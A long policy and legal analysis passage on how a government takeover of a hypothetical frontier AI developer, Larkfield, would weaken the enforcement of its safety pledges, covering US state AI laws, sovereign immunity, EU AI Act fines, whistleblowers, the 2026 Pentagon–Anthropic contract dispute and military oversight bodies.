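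The FTC might also be unwilling to use whatever power it kept to sue a company that the president controls. Its chairman sits on the White House's AI task force, according to Engadget, and the president removed two of its commissioners in March 2025.

### State laws on frontier developers

New York and Illinois, like California, require large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, and they use the same $500 million revenue test. All three laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. By the time it releases a model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or whether it is following its framework.

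| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
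| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Larkfield earns $1 million about every 13 minutes, so the penalties alone would not deter it. The laws probably matter more for letting a state investigate a suspected breach and prove it in public. Private citizens cannot sue for the penalties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations, but California does not.

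All three laws leave gaps that the federal government could use. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, defines "person" with a list that includes companies and corporations and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has almost the same list. The Defense Department is clearly not on either list. A state-owned Larkfield would still be a corporation, but its lawyers would argue that the word "other" limits the whole list to nongovernmental organizations.

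New York also requires a new disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes. A privately held developer must name anyone who owns 5% or more of it, but a developer with a publicly traded owner must name only holders of 50% or more. A federal stake like the 9.9% in Intel would therefore not appear in a listed company's statement.

California's law makes more direct exceptions for the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and New York and Illinois copied this exclusion. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. So even without a takeover, the Defense Department could buy a model above Larkfield's threshold under a contract that requires delivery, and California might be unable to object.

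A developer must publish a report when it deploys a model, which is defined as making the model available to a third party. After a full takeover, if the Defense Department's own laboratory trains a model and the department's own forces use it, there is no third party, so the duty to publish does not arise.

A developer can satisfy some of the states' requirements by following equivalent federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois officials must designate the federal rules that qualify, and that those rules must be at least substantially equivalent. A federal owner therefore could not avoid those requirements just by writing itself a weaker rule, unless Congress overrode the state laws.

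### The limits on state power over federal bodies

A state could not regulate a federal laboratory just by rewriting the definitions, because states cannot tax or regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress clearly agrees. This rule dates from *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819, when the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a bank chartered by Congress.

The rule can also protect a federal corporation. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a government-owned company that sells electricity. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not require federal installations, including TVA power plants, to obtain state air pollution permits. Congress changed the law the following year. If Congress turned Larkfield into a federal corporation like the TVA, SB 53 would probably no longer apply to it unless Congress said otherwise.

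Buying shares in an existing company has a smaller effect. The US Treasury took about 61% of General Motors in 2009, and the carmaker remained a Delaware corporation subject to ordinary state law. California could probably still enforce SB 53 against a government-owned Larkfield that sold models to the public. California would have more trouble enforcing it when Larkfield was working for the federal government. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that California could not stop a private company from running immigration detention centres under federal contracts, because doing so would let California override a federal operation.

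### When someone can sue a state-owned company

Sovereign immunity prevents anyone from suing a state unless the state consents or an exception applies. The United States has consented to several kinds of lawsuit, but few fit a broken safety pledge. Someone with a federal contract can claim money for a breach, but usually cannot get a court to order the government to perform the contract. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims over negligence by federal employees, but not claims based on misrepresentation or on decisions that involve policy judgment.

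If the Defense Department had released the model in the earlier example of the fatal hospital attack, it would argue that the Act protects its judgment in weighing the danger against a military need. The patient's family could ask a court to set aside the department's decision as unlawful, but they would have to name a law the department had broken, and a voluntary pledge is not a law.

A government corporation is easier to sue, because Congress usually provides that it may "sue and be sued". In 2013, Gary Thacker was seriously injured and his passenger killed when their boat hit a power line that Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) workers were raising. The TVA claimed the same protection for policy judgments that federal agencies have. In *Thacker v. TVA* (2019), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defense because Congress had not given the corporation that protection. Claimants can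 sue a government corporation over commercial work, such as selling electricity, as they would a private company. It might still be immune when it performs a governmental function, but only if the lawsuit would gravely interfere with that function.

On that reasoning, a customer could sue a federal corporation that sold subscriptions to Larkfield's models, but a claim about a model the corporation built to choose military targets might fail. If the government had merely bought Larkfield's shares, Larkfield would have even less claim to immunity. The Supreme Court held in 1824 that the state of Georgia's part ownership of a bank did not make the bank immune from suit.

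A company's separate legal personality also protects its owner. In *First National City Bank v. Bancec* (1983), the US Supreme Court said that courts should normally treat a state enterprise as separate from its government, so neither pays the other's debts. It made exceptions for cases where the government controls the enterprise so closely that the enterprise is merely its agent, or where separating them would cause fraud or injustice. Bancec, a Cuban state bank, had sued an American bank, now Citibank, in 1961 for payment connected with a sugar sale. Citibank wanted to subtract the value of its Cuban branches, which Cuba had already seized. The Court allowed this because Cuba had dissolved Bancec and stood to receive the money itself.

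*Bancec* concerned a foreign state, and a claimant seeking money from the US Treasury would also need the federal government's consent to be sued. But the reasoning suggests when a court might stop treating a company as separate from the government that owns it. A government that approved each of Larkfield's releases, or moved its models to a ministry and left the debts with the company, would have trouble presenting Larkfield as independent.

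### Immunity in another country's courts

Many countries, including Britain and the United States, let people sue foreign states over commercial activity. American courts decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at what the state did and ignoring why. When Argentina delayed payment on its bonds, it argued that it had issued them to deal with a currency crisis. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that Argentina was not immune, because private companies also issue bonds. By that test, selling access to a model is commercial even if the profits pay for an army, but using the model in combat is not.

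Whether the foreign institute can enforce its agreement with Larkfield depends heavily on the form of the takeover. Suppose the agreement is a binding contract, and the institute belongs to the British government and sues in London. Under Britain's State Immunity Act 1978, a state-owned company is immune only for acts done in the exercise of sovereign authority. Refusing to perform a testing contract would probably not qualify, unless the refusal carried out some governmental function.

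If the Defense Department had absorbed the laboratory and taken on the contract, the institute's dispute would be with the United States, and its only recourse would be diplomacy. The Act's exception for commercial transactions does not apply when both parties to the dispute are states. Even where a British court can hear a case against a foreign state, it cannot order the state to perform a contract without the state's written consent.

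### Shareholders and charities

A developer's investors can sue if a false safety statement raised the price of its securities. After an explosion killed 29 people in a West Virginia coal mine in April 2010, investors in the mine's operator, Massey Energy, argued that the company had misled them about its safety record. A judge let the case go ahead in 2012, and it settled for $265 million. Investors usually lose such cases when they rely on general statements of good intentions. A federal appeals court ruled against Hewlett-Packard's shareholders in 2017 partly because the company's ethics code expressed aspirations rather than facts. A developer's statement that it tested a model and found it below its threshold is therefore a much better basis for a lawsuit than a statement that it takes safety seriously.

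Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf. In 2019, Delaware's highest court allowed such a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, because the shareholder had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of a frontier developer might face a similar suit if they never saw the results of dangerous-capability tests.

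These lawsuits depend on there being private shareholders. If the government buys every share, former investors can still sue over what Larkfield told them before the purchase, but nobody will buy shares in reliance on its new statements. The government, as sole shareholder, is also unlikely to sue directors who followed its instructions. Under a conservatorship, the shares may still trade, but the shareholders' power to sue on the company's behalf generally passes to the conservator, and courts can rarely block the conservator's actions.

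The attorneys general of California and Delaware also oversee OpenAI because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of its business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, they obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. If the government took the business, the foundation would presumably receive compensation. The attorneys general could still supervise how the foundation spent that money, but the foundation would no longer choose the people who release the models.

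### The European Union's fines

The EU would still regulate its own market after an American takeover. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. The European Commission can demand documents, test the model, and require the company to withdraw it. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can also fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or refuses to give it access for testing. This power of access partly duplicates Larkfield's promise to the foreign institute, but does not require Larkfield's consent. When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account any commitments the company made in an EU code of practice.

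State ownership alone does not exempt a provider from the Act. The Act's definition of a provider, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*, covers a "public authority, agency or other body". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows that the main exclusion is for AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them. If the Defense Department withdrew Larkfield's model from Europe and gave it only to the armed forces, the Commission would have no authority over it. The exclusion would not apply if the department also sold the model to European businesses, because the use would no longer be exclusively military.

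Many uses fall between those cases. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* discusses the difficulty of separating national security from public security, which includes much ordinary policing. A government would have a strong incentive to describe such uses as national security.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Larkfield's turnover is $40 billion, so its maximum fine is $1.2 billion. Whether that maximum still applies after the takeover depends on who the provider is then.

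| Form of takeover | Maximum fine | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Government buys 9.9% of the shares | $1.2 billion | The government's share of the loss is about $119 million |
| Government buys all the shares | $1.2 billion, perhaps more | The government bears the whole loss |
| Conservator takes charge | $1.2 billion | An American exemption from fines does not bind the Commission |
| Government gives orders | $1.2 billion | Larkfield can ask for a lower fine because it had no choice |
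| Statute vests the assets in a new public corporation | Possibly €15 million in the first year | The new body had no turnover in the preceding year |
| Defense Department absorbs the laboratory | Possibly €15 million in the first year; none for purely military use | Immunity may prevent collection |

If the government bought all the shares, the maximum fine could rise, because Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* reads the 3% as applying to the whole group's turnover. If the government also owned companies with $60 billion in sales and ran them together with Larkfield, the maximum might be 3% of the combined $100 billion, or $3 billion. EU merger rules generally combine the turnover of state-owned companies only if they lack independent power of decision, and the Commission might take the same approach here.

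Vesting could reduce the fine by more than 98%, only because the new corporation had no sales the year before. The Commission would probably resist that result. In a 2007 case about Italy's tobacco monopoly, the EU's Court of Justice allowed a competition authority to penalise a new state company for its predecessor's conduct if the same public authority had controlled both. The case is not an exact match, because Larkfield was private before the takeover and the court was deciding who was responsible for a breach, not how to calculate turnover.

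Collecting the money might be harder than calculating it. The Commission could pursue a state-owned Larkfield's bank accounts and data centres in Europe, but property that a foreign state uses for governmental purposes is generally immune. The Commission might also face US retaliation. After it fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, President Trump threatened to retaliate with tariffs, and he would have more reason to retaliate if his own government had to pay.

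### Money, customers and staff

Investors can refuse to fund a private developer they consider reckless, and insurers can raise its premiums or exclude the risk. After a takeover, the federal government could fund Larkfield from taxes and borrowing, and it generally carries its own risks instead of buying insurance. A 1958 law lets the Defense Department promise to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work, so Larkfield could lose its financial reason for caution even while it was still private.

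Customers can still enforce a pledge after a takeover as long as the owner wants their money. European hospitals could stop buying from Larkfield if it abandoned its threshold under state ownership. A government that had bought the company to earn a return would take that risk seriously, but one that wanted the model for a war might accept losing most of the $40 billion.

Employees may have the most leverage over a new owner. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. They were not defending a safety pledge, but they showed how much a laboratory depends on its researchers. A government that took over a laboratory could also lose staff if it ordered them to release a model they thought was dangerous. Their leverage would probably be greatest in the first months, before the government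 had found replacements.

People who joined the Defense Department could still resign, but it is a crime for federal employees to strike. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981.

Staff who stay can report what they see, and SB 53 protects those responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Larkfield must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, Larkfield must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois has similar protections, but New York chose not to include them (DLA Piper, 2026).

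This protection would be weaker after a federal takeover because California's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes lawful federal activity. An employee who reported that a lawful government release could kill thousands of people would not be reporting a catastrophic risk under that definition. To be protected, the employee would need to show reasonable cause to believe that Larkfield had broken SB 53.

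Inside the Defense Department, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act would usually apply instead. It covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It does not protect an employee who gives classified information to a journalist, though the employee can take the information to an inspector general. Intelligence agency staff have separate, generally weaker protections.

### Oversight from inside the state

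A takeover also gives outsiders some powers they did not have over Larkfield as a private company. Congress can already hold hearings on a private company, but it can also withhold a government laboratory's budget. An inspector general, an official who investigates a federal department from within, can demand its records. The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request documents from a federal agency, but not from a private company. The Act defines "agency" to include a "Government controlled corporation".

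Each of these ways to enforce a pledge depends on someone seeing the evidence. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified documents and many trade secrets. It also may not cover records that stay with a company in conservatorship. In 2011 a federal appeals court rejected a request for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac documents because the agency running the companies had never used the documents.

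For reasons of national security, the Secretary of Defense can stop the department's inspector general from carrying out certain audits, but Congress must receive an explanation. Presidents can also replace inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. That September, a judge ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

Even if the state is not immune from a lawsuit, secrecy can defeat the claim. After a military aircraft crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilians sued the government, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted that the government could withhold military secrets from a court. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures, and the families said it contained no secrets about the equipment on board. If a model caused an accident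 in a classified programme, a claimant might never obtain Larkfield's test results.

Independent auditors could check a laboratory without publishing everything they saw. Illinois lets developers impose security rules on auditors, including a ban on removing documents, and redact the published report. But the duty to be audited may end when Larkfield is no longer nongovernmental. DLA Piper describes a proposal for the federal government to license and oversee auditors of large developers. If it became law and the government then bought Larkfield, the government would be licensing the auditors of its own company.

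Oversight by these bodies also works differently from the lawsuits it replaces. A congressional committee can ask why Larkfield raised its threshold, and an inspector general can report that managers ignored their own procedures, but neither can order the government to keep a voluntary pledge. Congress could require that by law, but the president might veto the bill.

The table compares a private Larkfield with the two forms of federal takeover. "Remains" means the lever works much as before, even if the government has more ways to resist it.

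| Lever | Private company | State-owned enterprise | State organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC action over deceptive statements | Available | Weakens: the president influences both sides | Vanishes |
| California's SB 53 | Available | Weakens: gives way to federal contracts | Vanishes |
| New York's and Illinois's laws | Available from 2027 | Weaken: Larkfield may not be "nongovernmental" | Vanish |
| EU fines and testing | Available | Remain for models offered in Europe | Weaken; vanish for purely military use |
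| Investors' lawsuits over new statements | Available | Vanish once the state owns every share | Vanish |
| Shareholder suits against directors | Available | Vanish in practice | Vanish |
| Contract claims in US courts | Available | Remain for commercial contracts | Weaken: usually money only |
| The foreign institute's claim in its own courts | Available if the contract is binding | Remains for commercial acts | Vanishes in most cases |
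| Negligence claims | Available | Remain for commercial activity | Weaken: policy judgments are exempt |
| Investors and insurers | Strong | Weaken: the state can supply the money | Vanish |
| Customers | Strong | Remain if the state wants the revenue | Weaken |
| Resignations | Strong | Remain | Remain, but strikes are illegal |
| Whistleblower protection | Depends on the state | Weakens: excludes lawful federal activity | Weakens: federal rules limit classified disclosures |
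| Congress's control of the budget | Little effect | New, if Larkfield needs public money | New |
| Inspectors general and freedom of information | Little effect | New, if the statutes cover Larkfield | New, but secrecy limits them |

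## Which pledges can be kept under a government chain of command

If Larkfield's new owner wants to keep the company's promises, the loss of outside enforcers matters less than whether a government can do what Larkfield promised. A private company's board can refuse an official's request and accept the consequences, but after a takeover, the people who run the laboratory take orders from the people who want to use the model.

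### The promises, clause by clause

The promise to stop is the hardest to keep. Suppose the Defense Department has absorbed Larkfield's laboratory, and the defense secretary orders the laboratory's director to resume work she halted on the model that exceeded the threshold. If she is a military officer, she must obey a lawful order, and a voluntary pledge doesn't make an order unlawful. If she is a civilian, she can refuse, but the department can probably dismiss her. Federal law protects civil servants who refuse to break a law, rule or regulation, so she would be much safer if the threshold were in a regulation rather than only in a framework.

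Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because it feared that careless competitors would carry on. A government that does want to stop has less reason for this fear than a private company, because it can use regulation to make Larkfield's domestic competitors stop too. It can't regulate foreign developers, though, and fear of them may well be why it took over Larkfield.

The home government's advice on thresholds is worth little once that government owns the company. Its officials were useful advisers partly because they had no stake in the model's success, and ownership gives them one. The government could get somewhat more independent advice from a department that doesn't run the company, such as the health ministry for a biological threshold. That would help if the ministry running the company were overeager, but not if the pressure came from a president or prime minister who commands both.

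A state can partly keep the promise of transparency. It can publish the framework, as the Pentagon does with its main directive on autonomous weapons, but test results will be harder to publish. President Obama's 2009 order on classification let officials classify information about the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems related to national security if disclosure could be expected to cause damage. A report on what a military model can and can't do would easily qualify. The order forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely check officials' reasons.

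The Atomic Energy Act limits what even a private developer can publish about testing a model's nuclear knowledge, because information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Seoul text also exempts information whose release would increase risk. A state could therefore comply with the text while publishing far less than Larkfield did, perhaps only the fact that a model had crossed a threshold.

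After a takeover, the home government already has the details too sensitive to publish, so the promise to share them with "trusted actors" adds a check only if someone else receives them too. States sometimes share their most dangerous secrets with allies. The United States and Britain, for example, have exchanged nuclear weapons information under a treaty since 1958. The home government could similarly give the foreign institute access to Larkfield's models if the institute belonged to a close ally and its staff had security clearances. But a state that receives secrets usually needs permission to pass them on, so the institute might discover a serious danger and be unable to warn anyone else.

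Clearances also make outside testing possible, but the government decides who gets one. The US Supreme Court said in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts seldom second-guess a refusal. Testers who depend on the laboratory's owner for access have a reason not to upset that owner. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, had advised the US government on defense for almost sixty years when the Pentagon ended its contract in 2019. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons then took over the contract, and the group survived. Larkfield's testers would likewise be more secure if more than one department could hire them.

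A state may keep a pledge to protect model weights better than a company would. It can store them on networks disconnected from the internet, investigate staff, and use its intelligence services to detect foreign spies. It also has its own strong interest in keeping the pledge, because a rival that stole the weights would gain the same weapon.

But governments also lose secrets. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. The following month, attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted hospitals across England. Thieves could similarly use stolen weights against the public. A government that distributed Larkfield's model to many military commands and contractors would also have more copies to guard.

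### The Pentagon demands "all lawful uses"

As far as is publicly known, no government has applied these tests to a safety framework. But in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over the related question of whether a private company can limit what the military does with its model.

The dispute produced two court rulings, of which the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fuller account of the facts. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, spent 18 months vetting the company before giving it a top-secret clearance. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

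Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, and it couldn't alter the model or shut it down after delivery, so it relied on the contract to enforce these limits.

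In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael kept exchanging draft wording by email.

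Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers that would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

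The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defense. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two statutes. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

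### What the Defense Production Act could have compelled

Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court decided whether it would have worked. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War and has to renew most of its powers periodically. The president can use it to make companies accept contracts needed for national defense and perform them before other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

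Suppose the government had ordered the existing version of Claude without the two contractual limits. Under the Act's regulations, a supplier can generally reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were such terms. The government could have replied that the exception was meant for ordinary commercial terms, like price and payment, and also pointed out that the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise reject.

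The government would have had a weaker case if it had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its built-in refusals. The regulations also let a supplier reject orders for products it doesn't supply, and a model without those refusals is arguably a different product. For the same reason, a government could more easily defend an order to deliver Larkfield's finished model than one to remove its safeguards, though a court could still strike down either order.

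The government could use the Act to make an AI company work for it, but not to seize the company. It would need another law to take ownership. The Act originally allowed the president to requisition some kinds of property, but that power lapsed in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from taking over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, thought the threat to use the Act undermined the government's argument. Using it would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, yet within days the government was calling the company a danger to national security.

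### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two statutes had different rules about where to challenge a designation. In the following weeks, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses.

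On 27 August the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. The statute at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to understand. She added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

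A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute about whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in a military operation overseas. The court held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

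The majority held that the government didn't need to show that Anthropic had a bad motive. It accepted that Judge Lin could reasonably find that Anthropic had none, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive conduct, like the words around it in the statute. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked.

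The evidence about Claude's reliability looks weak in Judge Lin's account. The refusals she discusses affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. The argument about the overseas operation began with an executive's remark to a military software supplier, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. But Michael also testified that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, which, if true, would have given a commander good reason to worry.

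The outcomes differed in large part because Judge Lin examined the government's reasons more closely than the appeals court did. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court required only that the secretary's decision be reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because of national security. Judge Lin compared the government's reasons with what officials had written and done at the time, and concluded that they were probably a pretext.

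On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts under the 2018 Act. Judge Lin's permanent injunction still stands, so the government can't enforce the broader measures she struck down (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

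### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government argues that elected leaders and the law should determine what the military does, and that a supplier that sets extra limits gives its executives a share in those decisions. It also says that commanders need to know in advance whether a model will work. The appeals court majority called the prospect of constrained models shutting down during operations "deeply sobering" (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he thinks Judge Lin underestimated the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

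Anthropic argued mainly from its knowledge of the model. It told the department that Claude couldn't yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

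The department has a strong case for buying from someone else, but a much weaker one for forbidding its contractors to do any business with Anthropic, because such a ban would not make any military system more reliable. Lawfare had similarly argued before the rulings that the government could drop a supplier without using extraordinary powers.

### Use limits and risk thresholds

Anthropic kept its two limits, so a private company can resist a government that threatens to use both its buying power and its legal powers. But Anthropic estimated that the measures before Judge Lin would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they came back into force. It could bear the risk partly because private customers and investors remained enthusiastic, and its valuation reportedly rose above $900 billion. A smaller company that depended on government contracts might have given in. Anthropic could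 also refuse to sell, which Larkfield could not do once the buyer owned it.

Anthropic kept its use limits under intense government pressure, but the dispute is weaker evidence of whether a company would keep its safety framework under such pressure. The use limits concerned what a customer could do with a model Anthropic had already released, whereas the framework's thresholds determine whether a company should develop or release a model at all. Hegseth's ultimatum didn't require Anthropic to release anything above a threshold. On 24 February, the day he delivered it, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with a much weaker one, without any known demand from the government.

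The appeals court's reasoning could still affect safety frameworks. Developers rely partly on training to bring a model's risk below a threshold, and the D.C. Circuit mentioned training Claude not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons as one of Anthropic's restrictions. If training a model to refuse requests counts as manipulating it, the government could treat Larkfield's safeguards as a supply chain risk even if Larkfield added them in good faith. The government would still have to determine that excluding Larkfield was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the appeals court's deference suggests this might not be difficult.

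### The military's rules on autonomous weapons

If suppliers must allow any lawful use, the remaining limits are the law and the military's own rules. For AI weapons, the most important of these rules is Directive 3000.09. The table describes its January 2023 version and two newer measures.

| Rule | What it requires | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: human judgment | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The department can rewrite the directive, but must notify Congress |
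| Directive 3000.09: senior review | Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use | The deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need |
| Directive 3000.09: legal review | Lawyers must check that a weapon complies with the law | The waiver does not cover this |
| Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 | AI contracts must allow any lawful use | The secretary |
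| Congress's statement of nuclear policy, December 2024 | AI should not undermine human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Congress |

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack, and the word "appropriate" lets the department accept less human involvement in some situations than in others. This flexibility has a reasonable purpose, since a ship's crew may not have time to approve each shot at a swarm of incoming missiles. The directive exempts some systems built for this kind of defense from senior review.

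The review also has a different purpose from Larkfield's threshold. Reviewers ask whether a weapon will work as commanders intend, but a model might exceed the threshold because it works extremely well and could help someone kill thousands of people. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so if Larkfield's model exceeded the threshold because it could break into power grids, the military could use it for that without a review under the directive.

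Hegseth's January memorandum also created a board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. It is unclear how far this power extends to weapons reviews. Even without that power, all the officials who apply or waive the directive work for the secretary. By contrast, no official could waive Anthropic's contractual limits without the company's consent. That consent requirement made the limits more reliable as safeguards, and the department found it unacceptable.

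### Naval Reactors and the nuclear safety board

To keep Larkfield's promise to stop, a government needs someone inside it who can halt the work and can't easily be overruled by the officials in charge of using the model. The United States has tried two ways of giving someone this power over nuclear technology.

Naval Reactors is the office responsible for the nuclear reactors that power American warships. Its director belongs to both the Navy and the Energy Department, has direct access to both secretaries, and normally serves for eight years. The director sets and enforces safety standards and also oversees reactor design and crew training. President Reagan established this structure by executive order in 1982. Congress wrote it into law two years later, so a president can't abolish it by executive order.

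The office was stopping work long before it had this protection. In September 1954, during dockside tests of *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, a small steam pipe burst. Investigators found that the shipyard had installed the wrong kind of pipe. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme, had all the suspect piping replaced, and *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power the following January. The delay was embarrassing for a famous project, but the pipe could have killed the crew. The programme says its ships have since travelled more than 170 million miles without a reactor accident.

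One reason for this success is that a safe reactor is also militarily useful. The Navy could lose a ship and its crew in an accident, and foreign governments might close their ports to its other ships. But the ability that makes an AI model dangerous may be the very one the military wants. The director of a similar office at Larkfield would often have to block something useful, and would also be judging a model that the office had helped to build.

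The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is more independent but has less power. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee safety at the sites where the Energy Department makes and maintains nuclear weapons, and excluded Naval Reactors from its authority. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. They can hold hearings, demand documents and station inspectors at the sites. If they find a problem, they publish a recommendation, which the energy secretary can reject but must respond to publicly. The Board can't order anyone to stop work. If the danger is severe or imminent, it also sends its recommendation to the president, who makes the final decision.

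The Energy Department has accepted most of the Board's recommendations at least in part, so a duty to answer in public can be worth having. But the Board depends on the department for access. In 2018 a department order restricted the information its staff and contractors could give the Board and limited the Board's access to some facilities. The Board objected but couldn't cancel the order. In December 2019 Congress required "prompt and unfettered access", and the department revised its order the following year. The Board also depends on presidents to fill its seats, and in 2025 it had too few members for a quorum.

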